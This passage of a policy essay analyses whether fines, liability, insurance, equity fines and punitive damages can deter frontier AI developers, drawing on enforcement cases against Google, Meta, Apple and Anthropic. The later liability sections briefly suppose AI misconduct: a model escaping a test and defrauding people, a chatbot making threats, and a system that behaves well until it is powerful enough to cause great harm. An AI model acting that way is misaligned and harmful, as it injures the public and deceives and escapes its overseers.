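The Commission examined the practice again under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which bans the largest online platforms from favouring their own services in search rankings. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*, recounts that the Commission opened an investigation in March 2024, even though Google had redesigned its results to make comparison sites more prominent. In July 2026 the Commission found that Google still favoured its own services, this time in shopping, hotels, transport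 and sports results.

The new fine for search was €460 million, about 0.13 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue, compared with 3 percent in 2017. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent. The two fines come from different laws, and the Commission said that Google had made substantial progress, but a company comparing them would have little reason to expect harsher treatment the second time.

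Google had begun testing further changes by the time of the decision, and the Commission indicated that daily penalties were probably unnecessary. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that the company had to remove instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. Google opposes the law and so has a reason to exaggerate the damage, but the complaint suggests that compliance harms its business in addition to the fine.

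The Android case had a similar result. After the 2018 fine, Google began charging phone makers in Europe for its apps instead of requiring them to install its search engine. It later let users choose a search engine when they set up a phone. Most people still chose Google, so the company's conduct changed far more than its market share.

### Facebook's privacy promises

Facebook first settled with the FTC over privacy in 2011, without paying a fine. The resulting order, final in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme with an outside assessment every two years. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook broke the order. Four months after it became final, the company removed a notice telling users that apps their friends used could collect their data. It announced in 2014 that it would end this collection, but allegedly let some developers continue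 until at least June 2018.

Facebook's violations took place while PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor, was reviewing its compliance (Chopra, 2019, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*). Facebook had promised to behave differently, but in the terms of the deterrence model, the probability of a penalty (p) was low, and no fine had shown what a breach would cost.

Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC imposed both a fine and much closer supervision. For 20 years, Facebook must review the privacy effects of each new product, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter. He can personally face civil and criminal penalties for false certification. An independent assessor must do its own fact-finding instead of relying on what managers say, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

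The FTC commissioners disagreed about whether the penalty was large enough. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, argued that a court would have imposed far less. In the FTC's largest litigated consumer case, against the television company Dish Network, the theoretical maximum penalty was $727 billion, and the judge awarded $168 million. The New Mexico judgment weakens their argument, because one state has now obtained five times the federal penalty over the same scandal. However, that judgment came seven years later under a different law, and it may be overturned.

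Chopra objected that the majority had not estimated what Facebook gained from breaking the order. He believed the gain was probably well above $5 billion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* took the opposite view. The FTC's power to recover such gains was already legally doubtful, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the provision Chopra had relied on does not let the agency recover money.

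Facebook's conduct after its $5 billion fine in 2019 is hard to judge. In 2021 it shut down its facial recognition system, which the 2019 order covered, and deleted more than a billion face templates. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking that order too, partly because the assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme. Meta rejected the accusation. Even if the FTC was right, closer supervision exposed the problem within a few years, whereas the violations of the 2012 order became public mainly through newspaper reports. The New Mexico judge found wilful deception from 2010 to 2021, according to ABP Live's *Meta's Record Fine*. Most of that period came before the 2019 fine, so the finding is stronger evidence that the 2012 order failed than that the 2019 one did.

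### Anthropic's pirated books

Anthropic's case is the closest to the choices frontier developers face. The company downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a library for training its models. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies. The company settled with authors for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to change or delete any model, and the settlement covered only past conduct.

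Anthropic changed its practice before anyone sued. Court papers show that it had become "not so gung ho" about pirated books "for legal reasons", and in 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk and scanning them. Fear of a penalty apparently caused this change, since the penalty itself came later.

Whether Anthropic's piracy was profitable depends on how much the saved time was worth. At an assumed price of $20 a copy, seven million books would have cost $140 million, so the break-even probability of a $1.5 billion penalty is about 0.09. On price alone, a company that expected a higher probability should have bought the books. But buying and scanning millions of books takes much longer than downloading them. If the saved time was worth more than about $1.4 billion to Anthropic, the violation was profitable even after the settlement. That $1.4 billion is less than one percent of the $183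 billion at which investors valued the company in the month it agreed to settle.

### Studies of deterrence

Economists have studied fines more systematically in other industries, often by looking at share prices. In an event study, a researcher estimates how a company's share price would have moved with the rest of the market and attributes the difference between that and the actual movement to the news. Gregor Langus, Massimo Motta and Damien Neven used this method on the Commission's antitrust cases and found that shares fell by about 3 percent after a surprise inspection and a further 3.6 percent after a decision against the company. The fine accounted for less than a tenth of the loss. They attributed most of the rest to investors' expectation that the company would have to stop the illegal conduct and lose the profit from it.

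A smaller study of fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by Adrian Ford and colleagues, found that companies lost an average of about 1 percent of their market value in the three days after a fine was announced. In most cases this loss was much larger than the fine. Both results suggest that companies lose more than the fine itself, but neither study measured whether they behaved better afterwards.

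Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak came closer to measuring conduct in their study of bread prices in American cities. They found that bakers' mark-ups fell when the Justice Department had more resources for antitrust enforcement and after it prosecuted bakers for price fixing. The fines were small, and the economists attributed the effect mainly to the threat of lawsuits from customers, who could claim three times their losses.

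Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites around May 2018, when the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The number of outside technology companies that the websites used, many of which collect data about visitors, fell by 15 percent in the first week but returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. Regulators imposed few fines in 2018, so website owners may have feared enforcement at first and then learned how unlikely it was, but the study did not test the effect of fines directly.

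None of these studies isolates the effect of a multibillion-dollar fine on a very large technology company, because there are too few such companies and no similar unfined companies to compare them with.

### Whether fines are a cost of doing business

Critics often say that large companies treat fines as a business expense. When Ireland's data protection regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over location data, the privacy company Proton calculated that Alphabet generates enough free cash flow to cover the fine in about 55 hours. TechRadar's *Google will pay off its new €403M GDPR fine* quotes Proton's head of public policy as saying that such a fine is "not a deterrence". Proton competes with Google, but others with no product to sell have made the same argument. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments in Meta's child-safety settlement "peanuts",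 according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*.

Comparing a fine with a company's cash flow shows how easily the company can pay, but deterrence depends on how much the violation earned. ThinkProgress argued in 2019 that nobody could call Facebook's $5 billion fine severe or trivial without knowing how much the company had earned from the misconduct.

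Repeated violations are better evidence for the critics. The Commission has fined Google six times, and in a dissent on a case about children's data on YouTube, Chopra counted three FTC privacy sanctions against the company since 2011. The second, in 2012, was by his account more than five times Google's unjust gains, but a third followed. By the break-even formula, a sanction of five times the gain deters only when p is above 0.2. Still, a company with dozens of products and billions of users has many opportunities to break rules, and regulators watch it more closely than they watch smaller firms. Two or three violations in a decade could mean that fines failed, or that they prevented many more.

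The strongest reply to the critics is that the money was usually the smaller part of the penalty. Under the 2026 settlement, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent agrees, stop showing them "like" counts and give an independent auditor broad access, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). If the order works, it removes part of the future gain from the conduct, which a one-off fine does not. Daily penalties can also produce quick results. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple appealed, but it rewrote its European app store terms just before daily penalties would have begun.

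Orders can also fail to change a company's conduct. Ireland fined Meta in 2023 and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to the United States. Before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new data agreement with the US that made the transfers lawful again, so Meta continued them.

Another reply is that fines may have deterred violations that never happened. In a 2007 survey by Deloitte for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, competition lawyers estimated that for every cartel the office acted against, companies had abandoned or altered five others. Companies gave a higher figure. These are opinions rather than counts, and lawyers who advise on compliance may overestimate their influence. But Anthropic's decision to stop relying on pirated books shows that such cases exist, and the public learned of it only because other violations led to a lawsuit.

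### How far the record applies to an AI race

The gain in an AI race could be much larger than in any of these cases. With p at 0.25, a $25 billion penalty has an expected value of $6.25 billion. That is less than the value of a two-month lead in the earlier calculations, which was about $7 billion even when the winner kept only 1 percent of AI's economic value for a single year. If companies regularly broke rules for the smaller gains in the table, fines of the same size probably wouldn't stop them from breaking rules for larger ones. Even a fine that worked against Google's search rankings might fail to deter a much more valuable violation.

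In most of these cases, an order could at least stop the harm, for example by making Google rearrange its search results or Apple rewrite its terms. But no order could recover the data that a personality quiz had collected from about 87 million Facebook profiles for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Nor could an order recover a dangerous model that a developer had released for anyone to download. A developer that gains a lead by skipping a test may also keep that lead after paying a fine, as Anthropic kept the time it had saved by using pirated files even though it destroyed them.

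The companies in these cases also had years to respond to enforcement. Facebook broke its first order and received a stricter one, and Google changed its search page in stages over nine years. Regulators could learn from each failure because the company was still in the same business and the next violation would do roughly the same kind of harm. A developer that expects to reach a decisive lead within two or three years may never face a second order, so the initial threat of a penalty has to deter it.

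Governments may also protect companies they see as national assets. President Trump threatened Europe with tariffs after the Commission fined Google in 2025, and Kirkwood cites reports that the Commission delayed its 2026 decision out of concern about his reaction. EU officials denied any link between the timing and trade. If those reports were right, political pressure had already affected a case worth €890 million, and a European attempt to fine an American developer several billion dollars for breaking an AI safety rule would probably provoke more pressure.

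One feature of Meta's settlement seems useful for AI regulators. Meta's limits for teenagers become stricter if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar ones, with the default falling from two hours a day to one. This reduces the competitive disadvantage of complying alone while still setting a minimum from the start. A similar clause could require AI developers to run a basic safety test immediately, and a longer one, with the delay it causes, once the other leading developers are bound too.

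## Limited liability and developers that cannot pay

Google and Meta could each have paid any of the penalties above with less than half a year's profit. A younger developer may have no profit, and its reachable assets (A in the full condition for compliance) can be far smaller than the harm it might cause.

### The judgment-proof problem

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but do not have to pay its debts. The rule lets people invest in companies that they don't run and can't watch closely. It also moves some of the risk to a company's creditors and the people it has harmed, who bear the shortfall when the company owes more than it has.

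A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything it owes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

In the model, a company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, a(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society minimises x + a(x) × h. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any accident it causes but has assets A smaller than h minimises x + a(x) × A instead. Each extra dollar of care reduces the company's expected losses by less than it reduces society's, so the company takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

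Suppose a developer's model could cause an accident with $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. A developer that can pay in full reduces its expected liability by 0.8 percent of $10 billion, or $80 million, so it takes the precaution. A developer with $2 billion in assets reduces its expected liability by only $16 million, so it doesn't. The precaution is worthwhile for the developer only if its assets exceed $6.25 billion.

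Limited assets also affect the decision to enter a dangerous business. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company can lose at most $100 million.

These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the $50 million precaution, a developer that takes it avoids liability. The precaution then reduces the developer's expected liability by 1 percent of its assets instead of 0.8 percent, so it is worth taking for any developer with more than $5 billion in assets. Shavell proves more generally that companies need fewer assets to have an incentive to take efficient care under negligence than under strict liability.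 Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that strict liability probably gives developers worse incentives near insolvency.

Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, companies take more care under strict liability than under negligence. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway, so it is partly spending what its victims would otherwise have received. In the example, bankruptcy is so unlikely that this lowers the threshold under strict liability only slightly, to about $6.24 billion.

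### Limited losses and a large prize

Limited liability can also make a bad bet attractive. Suppose a startup worth $2 billion can release a model without testing it. The release has a 90 percent chance of raising the company's value to $3 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm. The owners gain $1 billion in the first case and lose their $2 billion in the second, so they expect to gain $0.7 billion. A company rich enough to pay for the accident would expect to lose $1.1 billion from the same release.

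If the harm were $200 billion, the startup's owners would still expect to gain $0.7 billion. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the developer, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people.

A startup that will run out of money unless it releases a better model has even less to lose, so the temptation is greatest for a developer falling behind. But the owners of a company worth hundreds of billions could lose that value in an accident, provided the law can take it from them.

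### Coffee's deterrence trap

The same limit applies to fines. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) called it the "deterrence trap". If a company with $10 million in wealth can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 percent chance of being caught, the fine must be $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company can pay. No fine can deter this company if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent. In the terms used here, fines fail to deter when p is less than G/A.

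In the earlier example, with p at 0.05, deterring a developer from skipping the test required a fine of more than $2 billion. A fine can therefore deter a developer that has $3 billion but not one that has only $2 billion.

Coffee thought the deterrence trap would arise more often with safety violations than with price-fixing, which is harder to hide because more companies and employees take part. People inside a company that breaks a safety rule can also tell themselves that they made a reasonable judgment, which makes intent hard to prove.

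Coffee doubted that lenders would finance a penalty too large for a company to pay itself if the company had just been convicted and might face more lawsuits. He also expected judges to be reluctant to impose very large cash fines, because innocent workers, customers and towns would bear some of the cost.

### Whether frontier developers can pay

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on how much it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) uses the cost of Hurricane Katrina and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States as reference points. The table compares these costs with the finances of a developer that has $2 billion and of Alphabet, which made a profit of about $130 billion in 2025.

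| Harm | Amount | Share that a $2 billion company could pay | Time for Alphabet to earn it in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage at SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe | $1 billion | All | 3 days |
| The accident in the example | $10 billion | 20 percent | 4 weeks |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 1.6 percent | 1 year |
| The pandemic in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.01 percent | about 120 years |

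Large technology groups can pay for any harm short of a national disaster, so the example's $50 million precaution is worth taking for them. No developer can pay for the national disaster in the last row. Friedman concludes that no AI company could cover a sufficiently large catastrophe by itself.

It is harder to judge whether independent developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could pay a large penalty. They have large revenues and very high valuations, but they spend heavily on computing power. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, two and a half times the revenue OpenAI was reported to be earning in September 2026. A company in this position depends on continued funding from investors.

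OpenAI and Anthropic can pay the fines in today's laws. The maximum European fine equals 11 days of OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, paid in instalments, before it had made a profit. The legal caps on fines are far below what these companies could pay. The judgment-proof problem matters to them mainly for damages after a large accident, or for a future fine big enough to match the value of a lead in the AI race.

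A court can compensate victims with a company's shares as well as its cash. After asbestos claims drove the manufacturer Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982, the reorganisation gave a trust for the victims a claim on as much as 80 percent of its shares. If an AI developer were still worth $300 billion after an accident, its victims could in principle collect $125 billion in the same way. But much of a developer's value depends on staff who can resign and on investors' expectations, and the developer might lose both after the accident.

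Other creditors may also be paid first. In an American liquidation, lenders with collateral have the first claim on it. Accident victims share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, and fines that compensate nobody are paid only after them. A regulator may therefore collect nothing from a bankrupt developer even when accident victims collect something.

A rich corporate group can also make part of itself judgment-proof, since a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies multiplied in American industries with long-term hazards, and concluded that firms were trying to avoid liability. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talc products into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy case in 2023 because the subsidiary wasn't in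 financial distress, as its parent had promised to fund it.

A technology group could try the same with a subsidiary that trained its riskiest models. European competition law largely prevents this by holding parent companies liable for violations by subsidiaries they control. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue in deciding which developers are large, but it imposes the penalty on the developer.

### Required assets and insurance

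The most direct remedy is to bar developers that don't have enough money to pay. In the example, a law could require $10 billion in assets. Shavell objects that this excludes companies that could pay for the harm they should expect to cause. A careful developer has a 0.2 percent chance of causing the accident, so its expected harm is $20 million, which a company with $2 billion can easily pay. The rule would also leave frontier AI to a few of the richest groups.

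Compulsory insurance avoids this problem because a company can afford the premium even if it does not have the full sum. Few developers with small assets would buy full cover voluntarily. A developer with $2 billion that takes no precaution faces an expected loss of $20 million, while full cover for $10 billion of harm costs $100 million at a fair price. Four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

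If the law requires the cover, its effect depends on whether the insurer can verify the precaution. If it can, taking the precaution cuts the fair premium from $100 million to $20 million, so a developer saves $80 million by spending $50 million. If it can't, the developer pays the same premium either way and has nothing left at risk, so it skips the precaution. The requirement can then make things worse, because a developer with $8 billion and no insurance would have spent the $50 million to cut its own expected loss by $64 million.

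*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that requiring liability insurance improves incentives to take care when insurers can observe care and dilutes them when they cannot. An insurer can check whether a developer has encrypted its model's parameters, but would find it much harder to judge whether the staff honestly tested the model for dangerous abilities.

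Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3 percent of the harm in the example. Later that year, insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

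Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would require developers to carry insurance before training or deploying advanced models. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarizes his proposal, under which the required coverage rises with a system's dangerous capabilities, whether measured or anticipated. A developer could go ahead only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford, which would give a more cautious party a say in the decision. If no insurer will sell the policy, the requirement amounts to a ban. Supporters may think a ban is right for a risk nobody will insure, but insurers also refuse risks simply because they have no data on them.

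### Fines paid in shares

Coffee's own answer to the deterrence trap was the equity fine. The company pays in new shares instead of cash. The shares go to a fund that compensates crime victims, and the fund sells them when it can get the best price. If a company has nine million shares and must issue one million more, the fund owns 10 percent of the company and every other shareholder's percentage stake falls by a tenth.

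An equity fine, which is paid in shares, can be much larger than a cash fine because the value of a share reflects the future profits investors expect. Coffee thought it especially useful against a young company with good prospects and little cash, which describes many AI startups. He also argued that it spares workers and creditors, since no money leaves the company. Managers' stock options would lose value, and managers would fear that a rival might buy the shares from the fund that received them and take over the company. A repeat offender could be fined 1 percent of its shares for the first offense, 5 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third.

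If a violation adds G to the value of a developer worth $1 trillion, and the penalty is to issue shares that leave the fund with a fraction s of the company, the owners expect to lose p × s × ($1 trillion + G). The table shows the fraction s needed to cancel the gain from a two-month lead when p is 0.25, using the earlier estimates.

| Gain from a two-month lead | Cash fine needed | Share of the company needed |
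|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $28 billion | 3 percent |
| $34 billion | $136 billion | 13 percent |
| $340 billion | $1.36 trillion | 101 percent |

A company that spends more than it earns would find it very hard to pay the first two fines in cash, but it could pay the matching fines in equity. In the third row, even taking the whole company would not be quite enough.

Coffee anticipated the objection that an equity fine would deprive risky industries of capital. He replied that cash fines drain more capital, and that few companies in the 1970s raised money by selling shares. His second point doesn't apply to AI startups, which frequently sell shares to pay for computing power. An equity fine would make their next funding round more expensive, so it would deter them more than Coffee supposed, but it would also slow their lawful work.

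Coffee answered the objection that the fine was unconstitutional by arguing that a state which can dissolve a company for serious crimes can surely take part of it. The last objection was that the fine amounted to "creeping nationalization". Coffee pointed out that companies short of cash already settled lawsuits in shares. He could also cite a regulator's finding that a subsidiary of General Tire was unfit to hold three television licences, partly because of the parent's illegal political payments.

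Coffee would have based the number of shares on the market price before the indictment, but a private startup has no daily price, and the value from its last funding round may be out of date. The threat of a takeover is also weak where outsiders can't win control. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's.

### Making shareholders pay

Lawmakers could also relax limited liability itself. For most of its early history, California made shareholders liable for their proportion of a company's debts, ending the rule in 1931. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman later proposed a similar rule for harm to outsiders. If a $2 billion developer caused $10 billion of harm, its shareholders would owe the remaining $8 billion in proportion to their holdings. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025,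 and a shareholder with a stake that size in the developer would owe about $2.2 billion.

Courts can already make shareholders pay by "piercing the corporate veil", but they usually do so only when the owners have abused the company's separate status. Shavell notes that extending liability reduces risk to the degree that the additional parties have money at stake and can control what the company does. A large technology group with a major stake in a developer probably meets both conditions, while a pension fund with a tenth of a percent has money at stake but no control. If shareholders were liable, shares might also move to investors whom the courts can't reach, such as foreign funds or shell companies.

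### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A court can't collect damages after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster may bankrupt the developer. But when a smaller accident reveals the risk, a court could add punitive damages to the victim's compensation, making the developer pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

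Suppose that skipping a test creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 million. Skipping the test also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a minor incident that causes $5 million in damage. If the developer must pay $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor incident happens, it expects to pay $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. A developer with $2 billion can pay the $1 billion, although it could not pay $1 trillion.

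The law would have to change a lot first. American courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not ordinary carelessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive damages in the example are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than persuading judges, and it would also let developers know the rule before the first accident.

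The proposal depends on warning shots, smaller accidents that come before a large one and share its cause. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts this limit and repeats it in an article for LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do great harm would cause no smaller accident for which to award punitive damages.

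Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A company could, for example, stop its chatbot from making embarrassing threats but leave the cause of the behaviour in place. Weil would therefore base the size of the award on how much the measures that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A court would need expert evidence on that, and experts disagree.

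### Sharing the bill across the industry

Under Friedman's proposal, other developers would pay what the responsible one can't. He models it on American state funds in which insurance companies cover the claims of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, measured by factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose the $2 billion startup has four rivals that would split the remaining $8 billion. The $50 million precaution is worth $16 million to the startup and $64 million to the rivals together. Each rival could pay the startup $8.5 million towards the precaution and still come out ahead, because its expected bill would fall by $16 million. Friedman hopes this common interest would lead developers to inspect one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling their models. They might need an antitrust exemption, because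 such agreements could otherwise look like a cartel.

The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that a company may take less care if it knows others will pay. Friedman thinks the cleanest safeguard is probably to make the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of assets, which would leave its incentive to take care as it is today. But he warns that this may not be the best rule for AI, because a failing company might be close to an important safety advance, or its staff and assets might go to someone more dangerous. He therefore lists alternatives, such as making the others pay once a judgment exceeds a fixed sum. Earlier help would weaken the incentive, though he suggests treating it as a loan.

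Free riding seems the more serious problem. Each rival would prefer the other three to pay for the startup's precaution, and none can easily check whether the startup took it. The sharing rule also makes a careful developer pay for a reckless one, and it can apply only to companies under the legislature's jurisdiction.

The rule raises the amount available for victims, but only by a limited amount. Weil, replying to a reader who suggested spreading liability among several parties, said that this would increase the harm a court could compensate by less than a factor of ten. American nuclear operators have a comparable arrangement, in which every reactor's owner contributes after a large accident at any reactor. The pool is about $16 billion, and Congress caps the industry's liability at that amount. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would cost a thousand times as much. Friedman also acknowledges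 that his rule has no effect unless courts find developers liable.

### Ball's case against liability

Dean Ball thinks courts should usually not hold frontier developers liable when customers misuse their models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he compares AI with other technologies that the rest of the economy depends on. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and nobody sues an electricity company because a customer misused electricity. He argues that a developer that had to pay for every misuse of a general-purpose intelligence would be paying for harms throughout society.

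Negligence law normally limits liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably foresee. Ball doubts that this limit would work for AI, because intelligence contributes to almost everything people do and it is hard to say which uses of AI would be unforeseeable. He adds that juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and that only about half of the money paid in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims. The federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to them. He also recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all.

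Ball proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customer misuse if they join a government-licensed private oversight body and meet its standards. This protection is worth most to companies that could pay a large judgment, so the developers that liability deters least, such as startups with little to lose, would also have the least reason to join.

Ball's objection doesn't cover accidents that the developer itself is responsible for. He accepts that OpenAI could and probably should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind.

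In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues the opposite, that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is the risk that developers impose on others. Ramakrishnan takes a middle position. He argues that strict liability would ignore the benefits that models bring to people who don't pay for them, whereas courts can consider those benefits under negligence law. He also warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. He concludes that liability after the fact is not enough on its own, and calls for regulation that lets the government or neutral experts check developers' work before harm occurs.

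### Penalties before the harm

Such regulation eases the problem of limited assets because it penalizes the missing precaution rather than the disaster. In the original example, the developer with $2 billion saves $50 million by skipping the precaution and adds $16 million to its expected liability, for a net gain of $34 million. With p at 0.25, any fine above $136 million deters it. Even with p at 0.05, a fine of just over $680 million is enough, which the company can pay.

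Shavell notes that how well safety rules work depends on how well the regulator chooses the precautions. A company that follows the rules doesn't pay for any harm it still causes, so it may train more dangerous models than it should. The calculation leaves out competition between developers. If skipping the precaution also brings a two-month lead worth $7 billion, the developer would break the rule even if it were certain to lose its entire $2 billion.

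## The delay between a violation and its penalty

Even if a startup can afford the fine for a missing precaution, the fine will weigh less in its decision whether to take the precaution if it expects to pay years later. The full condition for compliance accounts for this with r, the yearly discount rate, and t, the number of years until payment. The earlier example set them at 10 percent and three years, but both could be much higher for a frontier developer.

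### Discounting and the end of the race

A company discounts future payments because it can invest the money in the meantime. An established company might use a rate of 10 percent a year, and a young developer whose investors expect high returns might use 20 percent. At 20 percent, a $1 billion fine due in seven years is worth $279 million today.

A developer may also believe that someone will win the AI race before the fine arrives, and that the fine won't matter after that. Let w be the chance that the race ends in any given year. The race is still going after t years with probability (1 − w)^t, so each dollar of the fine is worth

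((1 − w) ÷ (1 + r))^t

today. If w and r are both 20 percent, the fraction is 0.8/1.2, and the fine loses a third of its remaining value with each year of delay. The table shows what a $1 billion fine is worth on the day of the violation.

| Years until payment | Discounted at 10% | Discounted at 20% | Discounted at 20%, with a 20% yearly chance that the race ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $909 million | $833 million | $667 million |
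| 3 | $751 million | $579 million | $296 million |
| 5 | $621 million | $402 million | $132 million |
| 7 | $513 million | $279 million | $59 million |
| 10 | $386 million | $162 million | $17 million |

In the earlier example, a $500 million sanction had an expected value of $125 million. With a seven-year delay, discounting reduces that to $35 million, and the belief about the race reduces it further to $7 million. The sanction needed to deter a violation that gains $100 million rises from $400 million to about $6.8 billion.

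Part of the gain is also delayed, because a lead in the race pays off only when the race ends. With w and r both at 20 percent, a prize received when the race ends is worth half as much today. If the lowest earlier estimate for a two-month lead, $7 billion, is its value when the race ends, the lead is worth $3.5 billion today. The fine needed to cancel it is then about $240 billion, compared with $28 billion when both the gain and the fine arrive immediately. The extra revenue from an early release arrives immediately, so the delay in the fine has its full effect on that part of the calculation.

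The result is very sensitive to w. If the developer thinks the race has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, the $1 billion fine due in seven years is worth $195 million. At 50 percent, it is worth about $2 million.

### Whether the winner would pay

A winner that cares about profit would still rather keep $1 billion than lose it, so winning does not by itself make a fine irrelevant. The winner might even be easier to fine, because it would have plenty of cash and the European cap on fines rises with sales. The cap would be $30 billion for a winner with sales of $1 trillion, compared with $2.1 billion for a company with sales of $70 billion.

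The European cap rises with turnover, so growth can offset the delay even before anyone wins. Growth of 50 percent a year exactly cancels the loss of a third in the last column of the table. Growth offsets the delay only until the regulator sets the fine, and only if the fine is near the cap.

The fine loses its force if the winner can refuse to pay. Governments have brought very powerful companies under control before. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining for decades. But when a judge fined one of its subsidiaries $29 million in 1907, then a record, an appeals court overturned the fine. A government that depends on the winner's AI for its defence might also prefer not to punish the company.

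A fine could also fail because a losing developer goes bankrupt before it pays, or because a catastrophe leaves nobody to collect. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that it would still have to pay after the race, the $1 billion fine due in seven years is worth $169 million, about three times as much as if it were sure it would not have to. Even odds seem a more reasonable assumption for a private company than certainty that it will escape. But deterrence depends on what the developer's leaders believe, and leaders who wrongly think they are untouchable will still discount the fine.

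### How long cases take

European cases against technology companies have often lasted longer than the seven years in the example. The durations in the table run from the opening of an investigation. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission aims to decide cases within 12 months.

| Case | Opened | To the decision or settlement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Google shopping results | November 2010 | 6 years 7 months | Final judgment after 13 years 9 months, then payment |
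| EU, Google Android | April 2015 | 3 years 3 months | First court ruling after 7 years 5 months |
| EU, Google advertising technology | June 2021 | 4 years 2 months | Appeal |
| Ireland, Meta data transfers | August 2020 | 2 years 9 months | Appeal |
| EU, Apple app store (DMA) | March 2024 | 1 year 1 month | Appeal |
| EU, Google search (DMA) | March 2024 | 2 years 4 months | Google may appeal |
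| FTC, Facebook privacy | March 2018 | 1 year 4 months | Payment after about 2 years |
| FTC, Amazon Prime | March 2021 | 4 years 6 months | Settled, so no appeal |

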